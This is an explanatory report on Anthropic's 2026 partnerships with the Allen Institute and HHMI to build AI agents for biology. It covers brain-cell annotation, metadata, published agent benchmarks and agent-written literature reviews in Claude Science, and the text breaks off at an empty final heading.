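# Anthropic's partnerships with the Allen Institute and HHMI on AI agents for biology

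## What Anthropic, the Allen Institute and HHMI agreed in February 2026

On 2 February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI language models, announced partnerships to develop AI agents for biology with the Allen Institute in Seattle and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which runs the Janelia Research Campus in Ashburn, Virginia. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools, running code and reading the results. Anthropic (2026) called the two institutes its "founding partners in life sciences" and said it was pursuing the work because laboratories now produce data about cells and brains faster than people can turn them into validated findings, meaning results checked against new evidence, such as another experiment.

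### The two institutes and their data

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his sister Jody Allen set up the Allen Institute as a nonprofit in 2003. It employs about 825 people, and much of their output consists of very large reference datasets about the brain, the cell and the immune system, which the institute gives away. Its first atlas of the mouse brain, public since 2006, shows where in the tissue each gene is active. Sharon Goldman (2026), in the Fortune article *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, described the institute's atlases as standard tools well beyond neuroscience. The newer versions resolve single cells, which makes them more valuable and much harder to analyse.

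HHMI is the largest private biomedical research organisation in the United States, with more than 300 affiliated laboratories. It also has its own research campus, Janelia, which biologists elsewhere know mainly for its tools. The most famous is GCaMP, a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises inside a cell. Calcium rises when a neuron fires, so a microscope can film activity in a living brain. Janelia's researchers also helped push light microscopes beyond what physicists had thought was their resolution limit, and they have engineered electron microscopes for tracing the brain's wiring. Janelia had worked with AI companies before Anthropic. HHMI says that earlier work with Google's connectomics group and DeepMind led to results including the first detailed map of an adult fly brain.

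Much of the data comes from two kinds of measurement. One is single-cell sequencing, which records which genes are active in each of many individual cells. The result is a table with a row for every cell and a column for every gene, so 100,000 mouse cells and about 20,000 genes make about two billion entries, most of them zero. Someone then has to make a series of judgements, each affecting the next: which cells were damaged, which differences come from the chemistry of that day's run rather than from the animal, and what to call each group of similar cells.

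Connectomics is the mapping of neurons and the connections between them. Researchers image a brain in extremely thin layers, and software follows each neuron from layer to layer. People then correct the places where the software joined two cells or lost track of one. Even a flawless map does not show what any of its circuits does. Janelia's scientists have already compiled images of more than 74,000 fruit fly brains, according to HHMI. Nelson Spruston, who directs the campus, told The Transmitter that he expects whole-brain imaging to produce datasets that people cannot handle without AI (*Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project*). In October 2026, the research organisation Biohub, two US government bodies and several technology companies committed $1.8 billion in funding, data, computing and measurement technology to producing biological data for AI models, according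 to Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026).

### How an agent works through a dataset

A chatbot would be of limited help with that table of two billion entries. It can explain how to group cells and write a program to do it, but the biologist has to run the program, notice what went wrong and come back with the error message. AlphaFold, by contrast, is a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence extraordinarily well but can do nothing else. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a narrow tool in a narrow domain" as praise for what even a narrow tool had achieved.

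The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Hannah Moran of Anthropic, who defined agents as "models using tools in a loop."

In a hypothetical but typical case, a biologist has single-cell data from the brains of six young and six old mice and wants to know which types of cell change most with age. The agent opens the file and works out how the table is arranged and which column holds each animal's age. It then writes and runs a short program that discards damaged cells, groups the rest by similarity and compares young with old. The output shows a group of cells that appears only in the old mice. This would be a remarkable discovery if real, but the agent checks where the cells came from and finds that nearly all of them belong to one animal, which suggests a bad sample. It rewrites the program to correct for differences between animals and runs it again. The unusual cells now merge into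 similar groups, and the agent reports the changes that remain.

Nobody wrote that sequence down in advance, and Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses this to distinguish agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the path and the model fills in the steps, whereas in an agent the model decides what to do next based on what it has just seen. *Building effective agents* warns that this freedom costs more and that errors can compound. By a rough calculation, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, with nobody catching its mistakes, gets all of twenty steps right about 67% of the time. In the mouse example, an agent that skipped one check would have reported a new type of cell that does not exist, in a report that read as well as a correct one.

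A multi-agent system divides such a job among several agents with different roles. Usually one agent coordinates, splitting up the task, assigning the pieces and assembling the results. Another agent often acts as a critic, checking the others' work for errors. Claude Science, an application that Anthropic released in June 2026, months after the partnerships began, includes both roles. According to the health-industry outlet HLTH (2026), the application's reviewer agent flags wrong citations, untraceable numbers and figures that do not match the code behind them.

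Agents also need a way to reach the files, databases and programs that a laboratory already uses. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) names two ways to do this, skills and MCP. A skill is a reusable set of instructions and code for one kind of task. For example, a laboratory can write its procedure for removing damaged cells as a skill, and every agent there will follow it. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting AI models to software tools and data. Its main appeal is that it reduces the number of connectors people have to write. Connecting five AI applications to forty databases would take 200 separate connectors, but only 45 with a common standard, one for each application and each database.

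### What each institute is to build

The HHMI agreement concerns agents for use in laboratories. Anthropic describes them as a source of experimental knowledge that connects to scientific instruments and to the software that processes their output. The work is based at Janelia and is part of AI@HHMI, the institute's AI programme, which began in 2024. The partners are to collaborate on the "ongoing development" of AI models as well as on their use, so that the needs of real experiments shape the tools. A later project, a specification for agents that operate laboratory equipment, began as a collaboration with Janelia. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) introduced it in August.

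The plan at the Allen Institute is for a multi-agent system that analyses data. Anthropic lists four tasks for the agents: combining different molecular measurements, such as those of gene activity and proteins; maintaining a knowledge graph; modelling how measurements change over time; and helping to design experiments. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links, for example between a gene and a type of cell in which it is active. The institute's own account, *Partnering with Anthropic to supercharge research to help cure disease*, followed on 10 February with a more practical list, mostly about describing, sorting and labelling brain data.

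So the HHMI agents are to work close to the laboratory bench, while the Allen Institute's are to do mostly computational work, and their mistakes would differ accordingly. An agent with access to a microscope can ruin a sample that took weeks to prepare. An agent that labels cells for a public atlas can introduce an error into a dataset that laboratories worldwide download and build on, and that error is harder to notice and undo.

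Anthropic wrote that scientific AI systems must provide reasoning that researchers can "evaluate, trace, and build upon", and that the Allen Institute's agents are to keep researchers "in control of scientific direction". Eight days later, the Allen Institute described the agents rather differently, as "autonomous" and able to "independently perform" the tasks on its list.

The two descriptions can both be true, since a scientist may choose the question and leave the steps to the agent. In the mouse example, the biologist fully controlled the scientific direction, but the work nearly went wrong halfway through, in a decision about a suspicious group of cells. Catching the error would have required a person to read the record of what the agent did, not just control the direction, so the promise of traceable reasoning matters most here.

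Anthropic did not specify in February what would count as traceable. The term could mean provenance, a record of the data, code and steps behind a result, which another person can run again. It could also mean the model's own written explanation of its thinking, which is easier to read but may not match what the model did. Claude Science keeps an auditable history of how it made each output, which is provenance and surely the more useful of the two for checking a scientific result.

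In return, Anthropic learns how its models perform in daily scientific work, which it wrote of the Allen Institute helps to expose "usability gaps and failure modes that don't appear in more controlled settings". This is plausible, because laboratory data often has unexplained labels and no answer key, unlike the tidy files in a benchmark. Anthropic wrote in *Claude for Life Sciences* that smaller arrangements, in which it gives laboratories free use of its models, similarly help it identify new applications for Claude. It expects the two partnerships to inform the development of Claude's life sciences abilities generally, which would reach customers beyond the two institutes.

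### Months into hours

Anthropic wrote that its collaboration with the Allen Institute would explore how agents can "compress months of manual analysis into hours". The institute put it more firmly, opening its page with "From months to hours" and writing that agents "will accelerate research".

Some evidence supports the claim that the work takes months. Grace Huynh, the Allen Institute's executive director of AI applications, told Goldman that some data analysis tasks do take that long, and the institute says that describing and categorising its brain data by hand also takes months. Neither organisation supported the claim that AI can reduce this to hours with a named task, a timed run or a comparison with a person doing the same job, so as of February 2026 that claim is best read as a goal.

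Even if the agents meet that goal, a project will not speed up by the same factor. A two-year study that includes six months of analysis would still take eighteen months if an agent cut the analysis to an afternoon, or nineteen if a scientist then needed a month to check the agent's work. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that cells take days or weeks to grow and animal experiments can take months or more, and he sees no obvious way to speed up many of these procedures.

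### How Cool and Huynh explained the partnerships

Jonah Cool, a cell biologist by training who leads Anthropic's life sciences partnerships, described the agreements to Goldman as a different kind of bet from AlphaFold. He called AlphaFold's achievement "incredible", but said that Anthropic wanted to work with teams across the whole scientific process and make AI part of their daily work. He described science as fascinating but also highly repetitive and often tedious, and said that more and more of the tedium consists of analysing datasets and converting them from one form to another.

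Huynh wanted to use AI more narrowly, on particular tasks where delays are long and an agent can plainly help. She wanted this help because single-cell data, imaging and connectomics together involve more than any one researcher can now keep track of. Many of her colleagues had already chosen to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which has become popular among computational biologists, and the partnership builds on that.

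Cool said these two institutes were chosen because other scientists depend on what they make. Producing a brain atlas or a new sensor faster helps everyone who uses it, so the benefit spreads further than that of a faster analysis in an ordinary laboratory. This is a good argument for choosing them, though any errors in their work would also affect everyone who uses it.

Cool also said he expects agents to help scientists decide what to test, starting with a problem that every laboratory has, which is that a researcher wants to run 100 experiments but has money for only ten. If five of the 100 would succeed, ten picked at random would include half a success on average, so an agent that could get three into the ten would be very useful. But it would be hard to find out how well the agent ranks experiments, because the laboratory never runs the other 90 and can't see which good ideas the agent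 passed over. To learn that, it would have to use some of its ten experiments to test ideas the agent had ranked near the bottom, and few laboratories with such a limited budget will be eager to do so.

Cool said Amodei's essay had inspired him. In it, Amodei forecasts a "compressed 21st century", in which AI could bring 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. Cool sees agents in the laboratory as a step towards that progress, but the connection is looser than the Fortune article suggests. Amodei's forecast starts from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, has robots or people carry them out, and invents new methods, and he explicitly distinguishes this from data analysis, which is most of what Cool and Huynh described.

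Amodei also guesses in the essay that about one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that powerful AI could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. If he is right, inventing the next GCaMP would bring larger gains than labelling existing data faster. Janelia does that kind of work, and it is slow. Alison Tebo, who leads a group there, told HHMI (2026) that a good biosensor should take months to make, not years. By Amodei's reasoning, the HHMI agreement may therefore matter more than the Allen Institute's, although the claim about months and hours belongs to the Allen Institute agreement.

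### The terms that nobody published

For all this description, the partners made public very little that would normally appear in a contract.

The February statements give no sum of money and do not disclose who pays whom, or whether anyone pays. HHMI's $500 million is the ten-year budget it announced in 2024 for the whole of AI@HHMI, not the price of this deal. Anthropic describes its collaboration as one part of that programme. Anthropic does offer free use of Claude through AI for Science, a scheme it started in May 2025. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) extended the scheme to 20 organisations and research groups in October. The February statements do not disclose whether the founding partners receive anything similar.

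They set no end date either, though Anthropic does sometimes publish such details. *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), which announced subscriptions for individual scientists in August, gave the number of places (10,000), the term (one year) and the price (free, or $15 a month for heavier use).

The Allen Institute says the agents will work through petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Much of what the institute produces becomes public, but failed experiments, records of what scientists type to an agent and some measurements do not. This unpublished material may be of more interest to a company that wants to improve its models. The partners did not say whether Anthropic may keep it or train on it. They also did not say publicly who would own the results of the work, such as a skill that an Allen Institute scientist writes, a DNA sequence that an agent designs,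 or a patent on either.

Exclusivity is the only term that later events clarify, at least for the Allen Institute. Being a founding partner of Anthropic evidently did not stop the institute from trying a rival's model. On 16 April 2026, ten weeks after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model built specifically for biology. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) listed the Allen Institute among the customers eligible for it from the first day, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* says the company is working with the institute as a customer. R&D World pointed out that OpenAI built a model for biological reasoning, whereas Anthropic surrounds its general-purpose models with scientific tools and databases, so the institute can compare the two approaches on its own data.

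The partners also set no public measure of success, such as a dataset and a date, an error rate the agents must beat when labeling cells, or a number of agent-proposed findings that new experiments should confirm.

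## Agents for sorting and analysing brain-cell data at the Allen Institute

The Allen Institute and Anthropic each listed four tasks for the agents. Only one, combining different kinds of measurement, clearly appears on both lists. To sequence brain cells one by one, researchers first break up the tissue, so they no longer know exactly where each cell was. Another method, MERFISH, makes RNA molecules visible under a microscope in intact slices of brain. It preserves the locations, but the institute's version covers only 500 of a mouse's roughly 20,000 genes. Combining sequencing with MERFISH lets scientists learn which genes are active in a type of cell and where those cells are.

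The other items on Anthropic's list are maintaining a knowledge graph, modelling change over time and helping to design experiments. Change over time is hard to model because sequencing destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell twice. The institute's dataset on the developing visual cortex of the mouse contains 568,654 cells from animals ranging from embryos to adults, and a model has to infer from these separate cells how one kind of cell turns into another. An agent that helps to design experiments might work out how many animals of each age to sample, so that one unusual mouse isn't mistaken for an effect of ageing.

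The other three tasks on the Allen Institute's list are metadata capture, annotation and DNA design. Metadata are facts about a sample that the measurement does not contain, such as the animal's age or the brain region the cells came from. Annotation means assigning cells to named types. The institute wants agents to do this by "function, shape, and other cellular properties".

DNA design fits less well with the rest, and the institute gives no example of the DNA it would design. One likely use is making enhancers, short stretches of DNA that switch on a gene only in certain cells. Researchers can put an enhancer into a harmless virus to deliver a gene to one type of neuron. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* (2026) reports that scientists in the BRAIN Initiative Cell Atlas Network (BICAN), a US government-funded consortium that includes the institute, have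 already built a set of enhancers for the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that help control movement. Anthropic left DNA design off its list, although Jonah Cool told Goldman that agents may come to propose new DNA designs from patterns that people cannot easily see.

Andy Hickl, the institute's chief technology officer, said that scientists have plenty of good ideas and that the difficulty is "having the capacity to explore them". He expects the agents to let his colleagues examine far more data and hypotheses. He is probably right about hypotheses that existing data can answer, since each extra test takes very little effort. But more tests will also produce more false discoveries. If an agent tries 1,000 ideas that are all wrong, and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, it will report about 50 discoveries. Retesting those 50 on data the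 agent has never seen would leave two or three.

### From a table of counts to a named cell type

The institute's scientists have already annotated cells from the whole mouse brain, using conventional software and a lot of checking by hand, and have documented the process in great detail. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) began with about 7 million cells, equivalent to 5% of the cells in one mouse brain. They prepared the cells in 781 batches, called libraries, each from a known part of the brain. The sequencing machine counted the RNA molecules from each gene in every cell.

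The team began with quality control. A cell with very few active genes may have burst before it was measured, or it may be a healthy cell of a type that contains little RNA. The team therefore set separate thresholds for four broad cell populations, including neurons and glia (the brain's supporting cells). About 4.3 million cells passed.

Clustering software then grouped the cells by their gene activity and split the groups repeatedly into 5,283 clusters. The team compared every pair of clusters, almost 14 million in all, and found 8,460 marker genes that distinguish them. The team used the marker genes for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off, to arrange the clusters in a hierarchy, and used MERFISH to find where in the brain each cluster lies.

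People then reviewed the result and found that some clusters consisted mostly of debris or of doublets, which are pairs of cells that the machine recorded as one. They removed these clusters and moved a small fraction of the others to different branches of the hierarchy. The finished atlas had about 4 million cells in 5,322 clusters.

In October 2025 the Allen Institute published a larger taxonomy covering 7,651,713 cells and nuclei. It merges this atlas with one from the Broad Institute, a research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had sequenced cell nuclei rather than whole cells.

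| Level | 2023 atlas | 2025 consensus | One cluster's labels in the 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | 7 (outside the hierarchy) | 9 | HY-EA-Glut-GABA |
| Class | 34 | 43 | 011 CNU-HYa GABA |
| Subclass | 338 | 414 | 090 MEA-BST_Lhx6:Nfib_Gaba |
| Supertype | 1,201 | 1,386 | 0376 MEA-BST_Lhx6:Nfib_Gaba 1 |
| Cluster | 5,322 | 6,721 | 1543 MEA-BST_Lhx6:Nfib_Gaba 1 |

The labels are quite systematic. MEA is the medial amygdala and BST is the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, both regions deep in the forebrain. Lhx6 and Nfib are marker genes, and GABA is the chemical these neurons use to inhibit others. The class depends mainly on the broad region and the chemical messenger, according to BICAN's *Whole Mouse Brain Taxonomy*. Below the subclass, the labels in this example add only numbers. A biologist who finds that cluster 1543 changes in some disease can tell from the label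 where the cells are and what they release, but almost nothing about what they do.

### Where an agent can save labour, and where it can go wrong

Most biologists never build a taxonomy but want to identify the cells they have. *CellTypeAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard practice as comparing each cluster's marker genes with markers from the literature, which takes a lot of time.

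The institute's MapMyCells tool already matches new cells to an existing taxonomy without using a language model. An agent would save labour mainly on the work around that step. It can convert a file into the right format, detect when two laboratories have used different names for the same gene, choose a suitable reference, and research the cells that matched badly. This work is tedious and differs a little with every dataset, so it is hard to write one conventional program for it.

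An agent can also make mistakes at nearly every stage. During quality control, it could discard healthy glia if it applied one threshold to the whole brain, as many tutorials do. If it missed the doublets, it might report a neuron and a glial cell that were read together as a single new type of cell.

Batch effects, which are differences caused by how the laboratory processed the samples, are harder to catch. Yao and colleagues used two versions of the sequencing chemistry, the newer of which detects more genes per cell, and clustered the two sets of cells separately before combining them. They never used the older chemistry on several regions, including the striatum and the cerebellum. If an agent compared the cortex with the cerebellum and ignored the chemistry, it would mistake some of the effect of the chemistry for a biological difference. If it corrected too strongly, it could erase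 real differences between the regions. No general rule gives the right amount of correction. To detect the problem at all, the agent would need information about which regions the older chemistry covered.

Language models learned about cells from the literature, so they may repeat its older, incomplete names. Biologists named many types of neuron long before single-cell sequencing, often after one chemical messenger. In the 2025 taxonomy, however, 15 of the 22 messenger labels are combinations, such as glutamate with dopamine. A model that has read thousands of papers about "dopamine neurons" may well give that name to a cell that also releases glutamate, and a reviewer who has read the same papers may not notice.

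Some cells belong to types that are missing from the reference. Programs that learn from labelled examples cannot identify those types, according to *Artificial Intelligence Revolution in Transcriptomics*. A program that must always choose a label will give these cells a wrong one. Even the institute's atlas had gaps. Whole-cell sequencing had missed some types in the midbrain and hindbrain, so Yao and colleagues added 1,687 nuclei from another method, which filled out 33 clusters. BICAN's scientists found more gaps in the basal ganglia by searching the literature for classic cell types that were rare or missing in single-cell atlases. An agent that reads old papers could therefore help find missing types, although the same papers can mislead it about a cell's name.

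### What "autonomous" could mean for annotation

The institute's autonomous agents and Anthropic's researchers could share control of annotation if an agent ran the whole analysis unattended but every label remained a proposal until a scientist accepted it. The agent would list the evidence for each label and keep the data for cells it excluded so that someone could restore them.

If a scientist spent ten minutes reviewing each of the 6,721 clusters, the review would take about 1,120 hours, or 28 working weeks, which would undo the promised reduction from months to hours. The agent would have to pick out the doubtful clusters for a person to check. If it picked a tenth of all the clusters, the review would take less than three weeks.

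The accuracy of the labels would then depend on whether the agent flags as uncertain the clusters it has mislabelled. A wrong label that looks ordinary, such as the familiar dopamine neuron, would not be reviewed. The institute's experts could check for such errors by reviewing a random sample of the labels the agent was sure about. Neither the institute nor Anthropic has described such a procedure.

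### Metadata and the Brain Knowledge Platform

Much of the work in the institute's other three tasks depends on metadata capture. *Consensus Whole Mouse Brain #1*, an Allen Institute tutorial for programmers, shows how the data files behind the 2025 taxonomy are linked. Each cell's entry points to a library, the library's entry gives the brain region and points to a donor mouse, and the donor's entry gives the animal's sex. There are 1,434 libraries, with more than 5,000 cells each on average. Because the region is recorded by library, not by cell, one wrong region in the library table would put thousands of cells in the wrong part of the brain, and the mistake would carry into every later analysis.

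Missing entries also limit what an agent can study. Even a capable agent could not use half of the data to study the effect of age, because the files give no ages for the Broad Institute's mice, which supplied 3.7 million of the cells and nuclei. The Allen Institute recorded the ages of its own mice, which were mostly between 51 and 71 days old. It also has a separate dataset for studying age, with about 1.2 million brain cells from mice aged two and 18 months. Because each mouse's age was recorded, the institute's scientists could identify at least 14 clusters, out of 847, in which one age is over-represented. Most of these clusters are glia.

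Two laboratories that keep perfect records can also be unable to combine them because they use different terms. The caudate and putamen are separate structures in humans, for example, but form a single structure in mice, the caudoputamen, so a search for "caudate" would miss the mouse data. Shoaib Mufti, who directs data and technology at the Allen Institute, says that neuroscience "has long suffered from fragmentation", with laboratories labelling cell types differently and producing datasets that are hard to align.

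The institute's Brain Knowledge Platform is an open website that brings together large datasets from different species and methods. It relies on shared standards, many of which come from the BICAN consortium. One is an anatomical vocabulary that gives corresponding structures the same name in humans, monkeys and mice. BICAN is also adding its cell types to the Cell Ontology, a public dictionary of cell types that many databases use. MapMyCells can copy a label from one dataset to another, but a label such as "0376 MEA-BST_Lhx6:Nfib_Gaba 1" is of little use in a database that doesn't recognise it. A Cell Ontology entry links the label to a general term and records the evidence.

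BICAN has shown that this can work at a large scale. Its basal ganglia atlas draws on more than 17.4 million human, macaque and marmoset cells from several research centres. The scientists used software to correct for differences between donors, then checked that their cell types held up in a further dataset from more than 150 people. BICAN also records the data's provenance from donated brain to finished data file, so a user can inspect each step.

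Standards like these help an agent and also create work for it. It could read a laboratory's old spreadsheets, translate "caudate" and "CPu" into the shared terms, and ask a person about the entries it cannot resolve. This may be the best of the four tasks to start with, because people find it dreary and put it off, and mistakes are often easy to catch by checking the original record.

The same vocabulary supplies the terms for a knowledge graph like the one in Anthropic's plan. Such a graph might link cluster 1543 to the amygdala, the amygdala to fear, and a gene active in the cluster to a human disease. An agent could follow these links and suggest that the cluster plays a part in the disease. But the suggestion would be only as reliable as the least certain link. Unless the graph also stores the source of each link, one that an agent took from a single old paper looks the same as one that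 ten experiments support.

### Published tests of agents on single-cell data

Other groups have already built and tested agents for single-cell data. The most ambitious is CellVoyager, which chooses its own analyses. Alber, Chen and colleagues, who described it in *Nature Methods* in 2026, give the agent a dataset and let it work in a Jupyter notebook, a document in which scientists write code and see the results below it. They built it because most biology agents follow a user's instructions and so never try an analysis the user hasn't thought of.

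They tested the agent's judgement on 76 published studies. It read only the background of each study and predicted which analyses the scientists had run. It did up to 23% better than OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and o3-mini, according to Scriptorium's survey *Agentic AI for scientific writing and discovery* (2026). The agent also explored data on COVID-19, ageing and communication between cells, and expert reviewers consistently rated its findings as creative and scientifically sound.

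The prediction test is clever because it doesn't require anyone to decide what a good analysis is. However, it measures whether the agent plans as biologists do, which is a little different from whether it plans well. A brilliant analysis that the researchers had missed would count as an error. The expert ratings partly make up for this, but a finding that experts consider sound still needs experimental testing. Both comparison models were also old by the time the paper came out.

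Tests of annotation alone are easier to score because the results can be compared with existing labels. *Advancing automated cell type annotation with large language models*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which commercial language models labelled cells from Tabula Sapiens, an atlas of many human organs. The models were more than 80–90% accurate on most of the major cell types. CellTypeAgent also checks the language model's suggestions against databases of real gene activity. Chen and colleagues tested it on nine datasets with 303 cell types from 36 tissues and found it more accurate than existing methods.

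These are good results, but on a much coarser problem than the institute's. Telling a liver cell from an immune cell is easier than telling apart clusters 1543 and 1544, which belong to the same supertype. The CellTypeAgent test covered 303 cell types across all 36 tissues, fewer than the mouse brain's 414 subclasses. Even if an agent kept 90% accuracy at the lowest level of the taxonomy, it would misname about 670 of the 6,721 clusters.

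*BRAINCELL-AID* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which has two Allen Institute scientists among its authors, is the study closest to the institute's own plan. The researchers wanted to explain what the clusters in the 2023 mouse atlas do, because they estimate that nearly 90% lack a clear biological interpretation. They used three agents: one proposes a function for a cluster's marker genes, another finds relevant abstracts in PubMed, the main database of medical papers, and the third uses those abstracts to revise the proposal.

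The accuracy test used sets of genes whose functions biologists already know. The system succeeded on 68% of mouse gene sets without the abstracts and 77% with them. It also succeeded on 74% of human sets with the abstracts. The definition of success was generous, because the system could offer five answers and only one had to come within three steps of the correct term in a standard network of biological functions. The first answer alone is probably right less often than 77% of the time.

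Li and colleagues then applied the system to the whole atlas, which has no reference answers to check against, and produced descriptions for more than 20,000 sets of marker genes. They put these on a public website for experts to correct and call them initial annotations, which seems about right for that level of accuracy. The project came out in October 2025, before the agreement, and is not a product of the partnership. It runs on Meta's Llama models.

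*Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (2025), a broader test, scored agents on 50 analysis tasks using 18 measures. The agents had trouble writing high-quality code, keeping track of long workflows and retrieving the right knowledge for the situation. Losing track of a workflow is especially worrying for annotation, because an agent naming clusters at the end has to remember which chemistry was used at the start. Newer models have probably improved on this, but none of these studies tested an agent on the institute's full task, from raw counts to the finest level of the taxonomy. *LLM4Cell* (Dip, Zafor and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 58 models and agents for single-cell biology, lists standardisation among the field's open problems, so the percentages above are also hard to compare with one another.

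### Releases since February

As of early December 2026, the Allen Institute and Anthropic did not appear to have released any agent, dataset or paper from their work together. The institute may well be using agents internally, and ten months is not long for a scientific project, but outsiders cannot yet test the agents on any of the four tasks.

Several related projects have appeared, though none is an obvious product of the agreement. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the institute, has built agents that write literature reviews. The institute has also announced Bloom, an AI model intended to help find targets for gene therapy. In September, the Fund for Science and Technology (2026) announced AI BioDesign, which will use AI and large-scale experiments to explore DNA sequences that have never evolved. The project resembles the DNA-design task, but its collaborators are the Allen Institute,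 the University of Washington and the Fred Hutch Cancer Center.

Anyone can already connect Claude to the institute's brain atlases with a free connector that a programmer published in February. Scripps AI Enablement's *allenbrain-mcp* page describes the connector as an unfinished community project without the institute's official endorsement. The connector uses MCP and gives an agent read-only access to data on cell types, gene activity and connections in the mouse brain, so the agent cannot damage the atlas.

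## Writing literature reviews with agents at the Allen Institute

Jérôme Lecoq built agents at the Allen Institute that write review articles. To write a review, scientists read what others have published on a subject, often hundreds of papers, and draw conclusions from the combined findings instead of doing new experiments.

Lecoq had early access to Claude Science and built his system in it. When Anthropic released the beta version, it presented his system as an example of what the application can do.

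Lecoq knows how slow the ordinary method is. He helped build OpenScope, a brain observatory that the Allen Institute runs for scientists to share, much as astronomers share telescopes. Through OpenScope he coordinated a review of predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense and responds mostly to errors in those predictions. The review took more than a year of weekly discussions among dozens of neuroscientists and ran to 141 pages, according to Nejat, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature*. Neuroscientists use words like "surprise", "mismatch" and "novelty" in overlapping ways, and they test the theory with methods ranging from brain scans to electrodes, so two papers that seem to disagree may not have measured the same thing. Nejat and colleagues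 add that there is no established way to work new results into a finished review.

### One paper's path through the system

In a hypothetical paper, mice watch a repeating sequence of images until the experimenters replace one of them. Only one type of neuron in the visual cortex responds more strongly to the unexpected image, by 30%.

In Lecoq's system, a sub-agent reads the paper and extracts its central claim, that unexpected images cause stronger responses, and its key number, 30%. It stores both in an evidence database, as other sub-agents do for thousands of other papers. The system then plans the order of the review's argument and gives each section to a separate sub-agent to write. The agent writing about vision finds the entry and drafts a sentence that cites the paper.

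Other agents plot figures from the data in the database. One might collect every study that measured responses to unexpected images and plot the results together, so that the 30% becomes one dot among forty. Human authors often skip this step because it means finding forty numbers by hand. Nejat and colleagues point out that the 141-page review contains a lot of discussion but no compact numerical summary of the field.

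Finally, a critic agent checks whether the draft is accurate and whether each cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. Anthropic calls the writer and its critic an actor-critic pair and considers these pairs a key part of the system.

The first step is probably the weak point. If the sub-agent leaves out the detail that only one type of neuron responded, both the sentence and the figure will be wrong. A critic that compared the sentence only with the database would miss the mistake because the two would match. It would have to check the paper itself, and Anthropic did not say whether Lecoq's critics do that.

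### What Claude Science provides

According to Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)*, Claude Science runs on the same Claude models that customers already have. Its coordinating agent comes with more than 60 ready-made skills and connectors to scientific databases. Users can also create specialists, which Anthropic defines as named sets of skills, connectors and instructions, so a specialist in extracting evidence and a specialist in drawing figures can be the same model. Lecoq wrote roughly 20 skills for his system. Anthropic has not published them, but one might contain instructions for choosing a paper's key number and another for plotting numbers from different studies on one scale.

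Each time an agent saves a figure or a chapter, Claude Science keeps the old version and stores the new one with the code, software environment and conversation that produced it. A reader who doubts one of the forty dots could trace it to the code and data used to draw it. In an ordinary review, the reader gets a citation and has to guess how carefully the author read the paper.

The built-in reviewer agent depends on these records. Anthropic describes it as a separate check that re-reads Claude's recent answers, the saved files and the log of what ran. It looks for problems such as a result Claude reported without running any analysis, or a reference whose link leads to a different article. It does not re-run analyses or judge whether the method suited the research question. When it finds a problem, Claude must either correct the work or explain why the finding doesn't apply, so Claude can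 reject a finding. The user can see the finding and open the reviewer's reasoning, which provides some protection, but few people will do this for every finding across ten reviews of a hundred pages.

Users can add their own checks to the reviewer but cannot remove the standard ones. Automatic review is on by default for all plans that include the application except Pro, where users have to turn it on for each session. In its *Claude Science* documentation, Anthropic warns that the reviewer "reduces, but doesn't eliminate, errors" and tells users to verify results before publishing.

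### Ten reviews

Anthropic reports that such a review could take Lecoq's team as long as two years, and that he now has about ten, many of them longer than 100 pages. Researchers had been testing Claude Science for only a few months by then. Even if the reviews needed much more work, this would be far faster than before.

Others have also found the application fast. On the day it was released, a University of Virginia researcher gave it a literature review and a neglected data project, and it worked for a couple of hours without help. Some of the results were wrong the first time, but *Test Driving Claude Science* (2026) calls the application "definitely a step change".

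The quality of Lecoq's reviews is hard to judge. They did not appear to be public as of early December 2026, even as preprints, and no outside expert seems to have published an assessment of them. Anthropic did not name their subjects or say whether any journal had accepted one. It also did not give an error rate, before or after the critics' checks, or say how many hours people spent checking. Anthropic reported that the group of another early user, the epidemiologist Stephen Francis, had independently validated the application's results. It reported only that reviewer agents had checked the citations in Lecoq's reviews and that his team was working with experts to improve the critics.

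The comparison with two years is also loose. Two years is the longest a review took, and it presumably includes long stretches when the scientists were doing other things. It also includes time spent learning. Tay, in *Are AI Tools Killing Review Articles?*, argues that graduate students write reviews partly to build the understanding they need for original research, and asks what happens to them if AI does that thinking. A student who receives a finished 100-page review saves a lot of time, but may not know the field nearly as well as one who wrote it.

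Checking the citations, at least, should not cancel out the time saved. If a review has 500 citations and a person needs five minutes to compare each with its source, the check takes about 42 hours, or roughly one working week. Checking all ten reviews would take about ten weeks. The work would be tedious but short compared with two years per review, and it would give Lecoq's team a measured error rate to publish.

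Readers may find it harder to keep up when one laboratory produces ten 100-page reviews, or 1,000 pages in total. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workbench for the lab* (2026) raises the worry that such tools could flood an already strained scientific literature.

### Lecoq's own reservations

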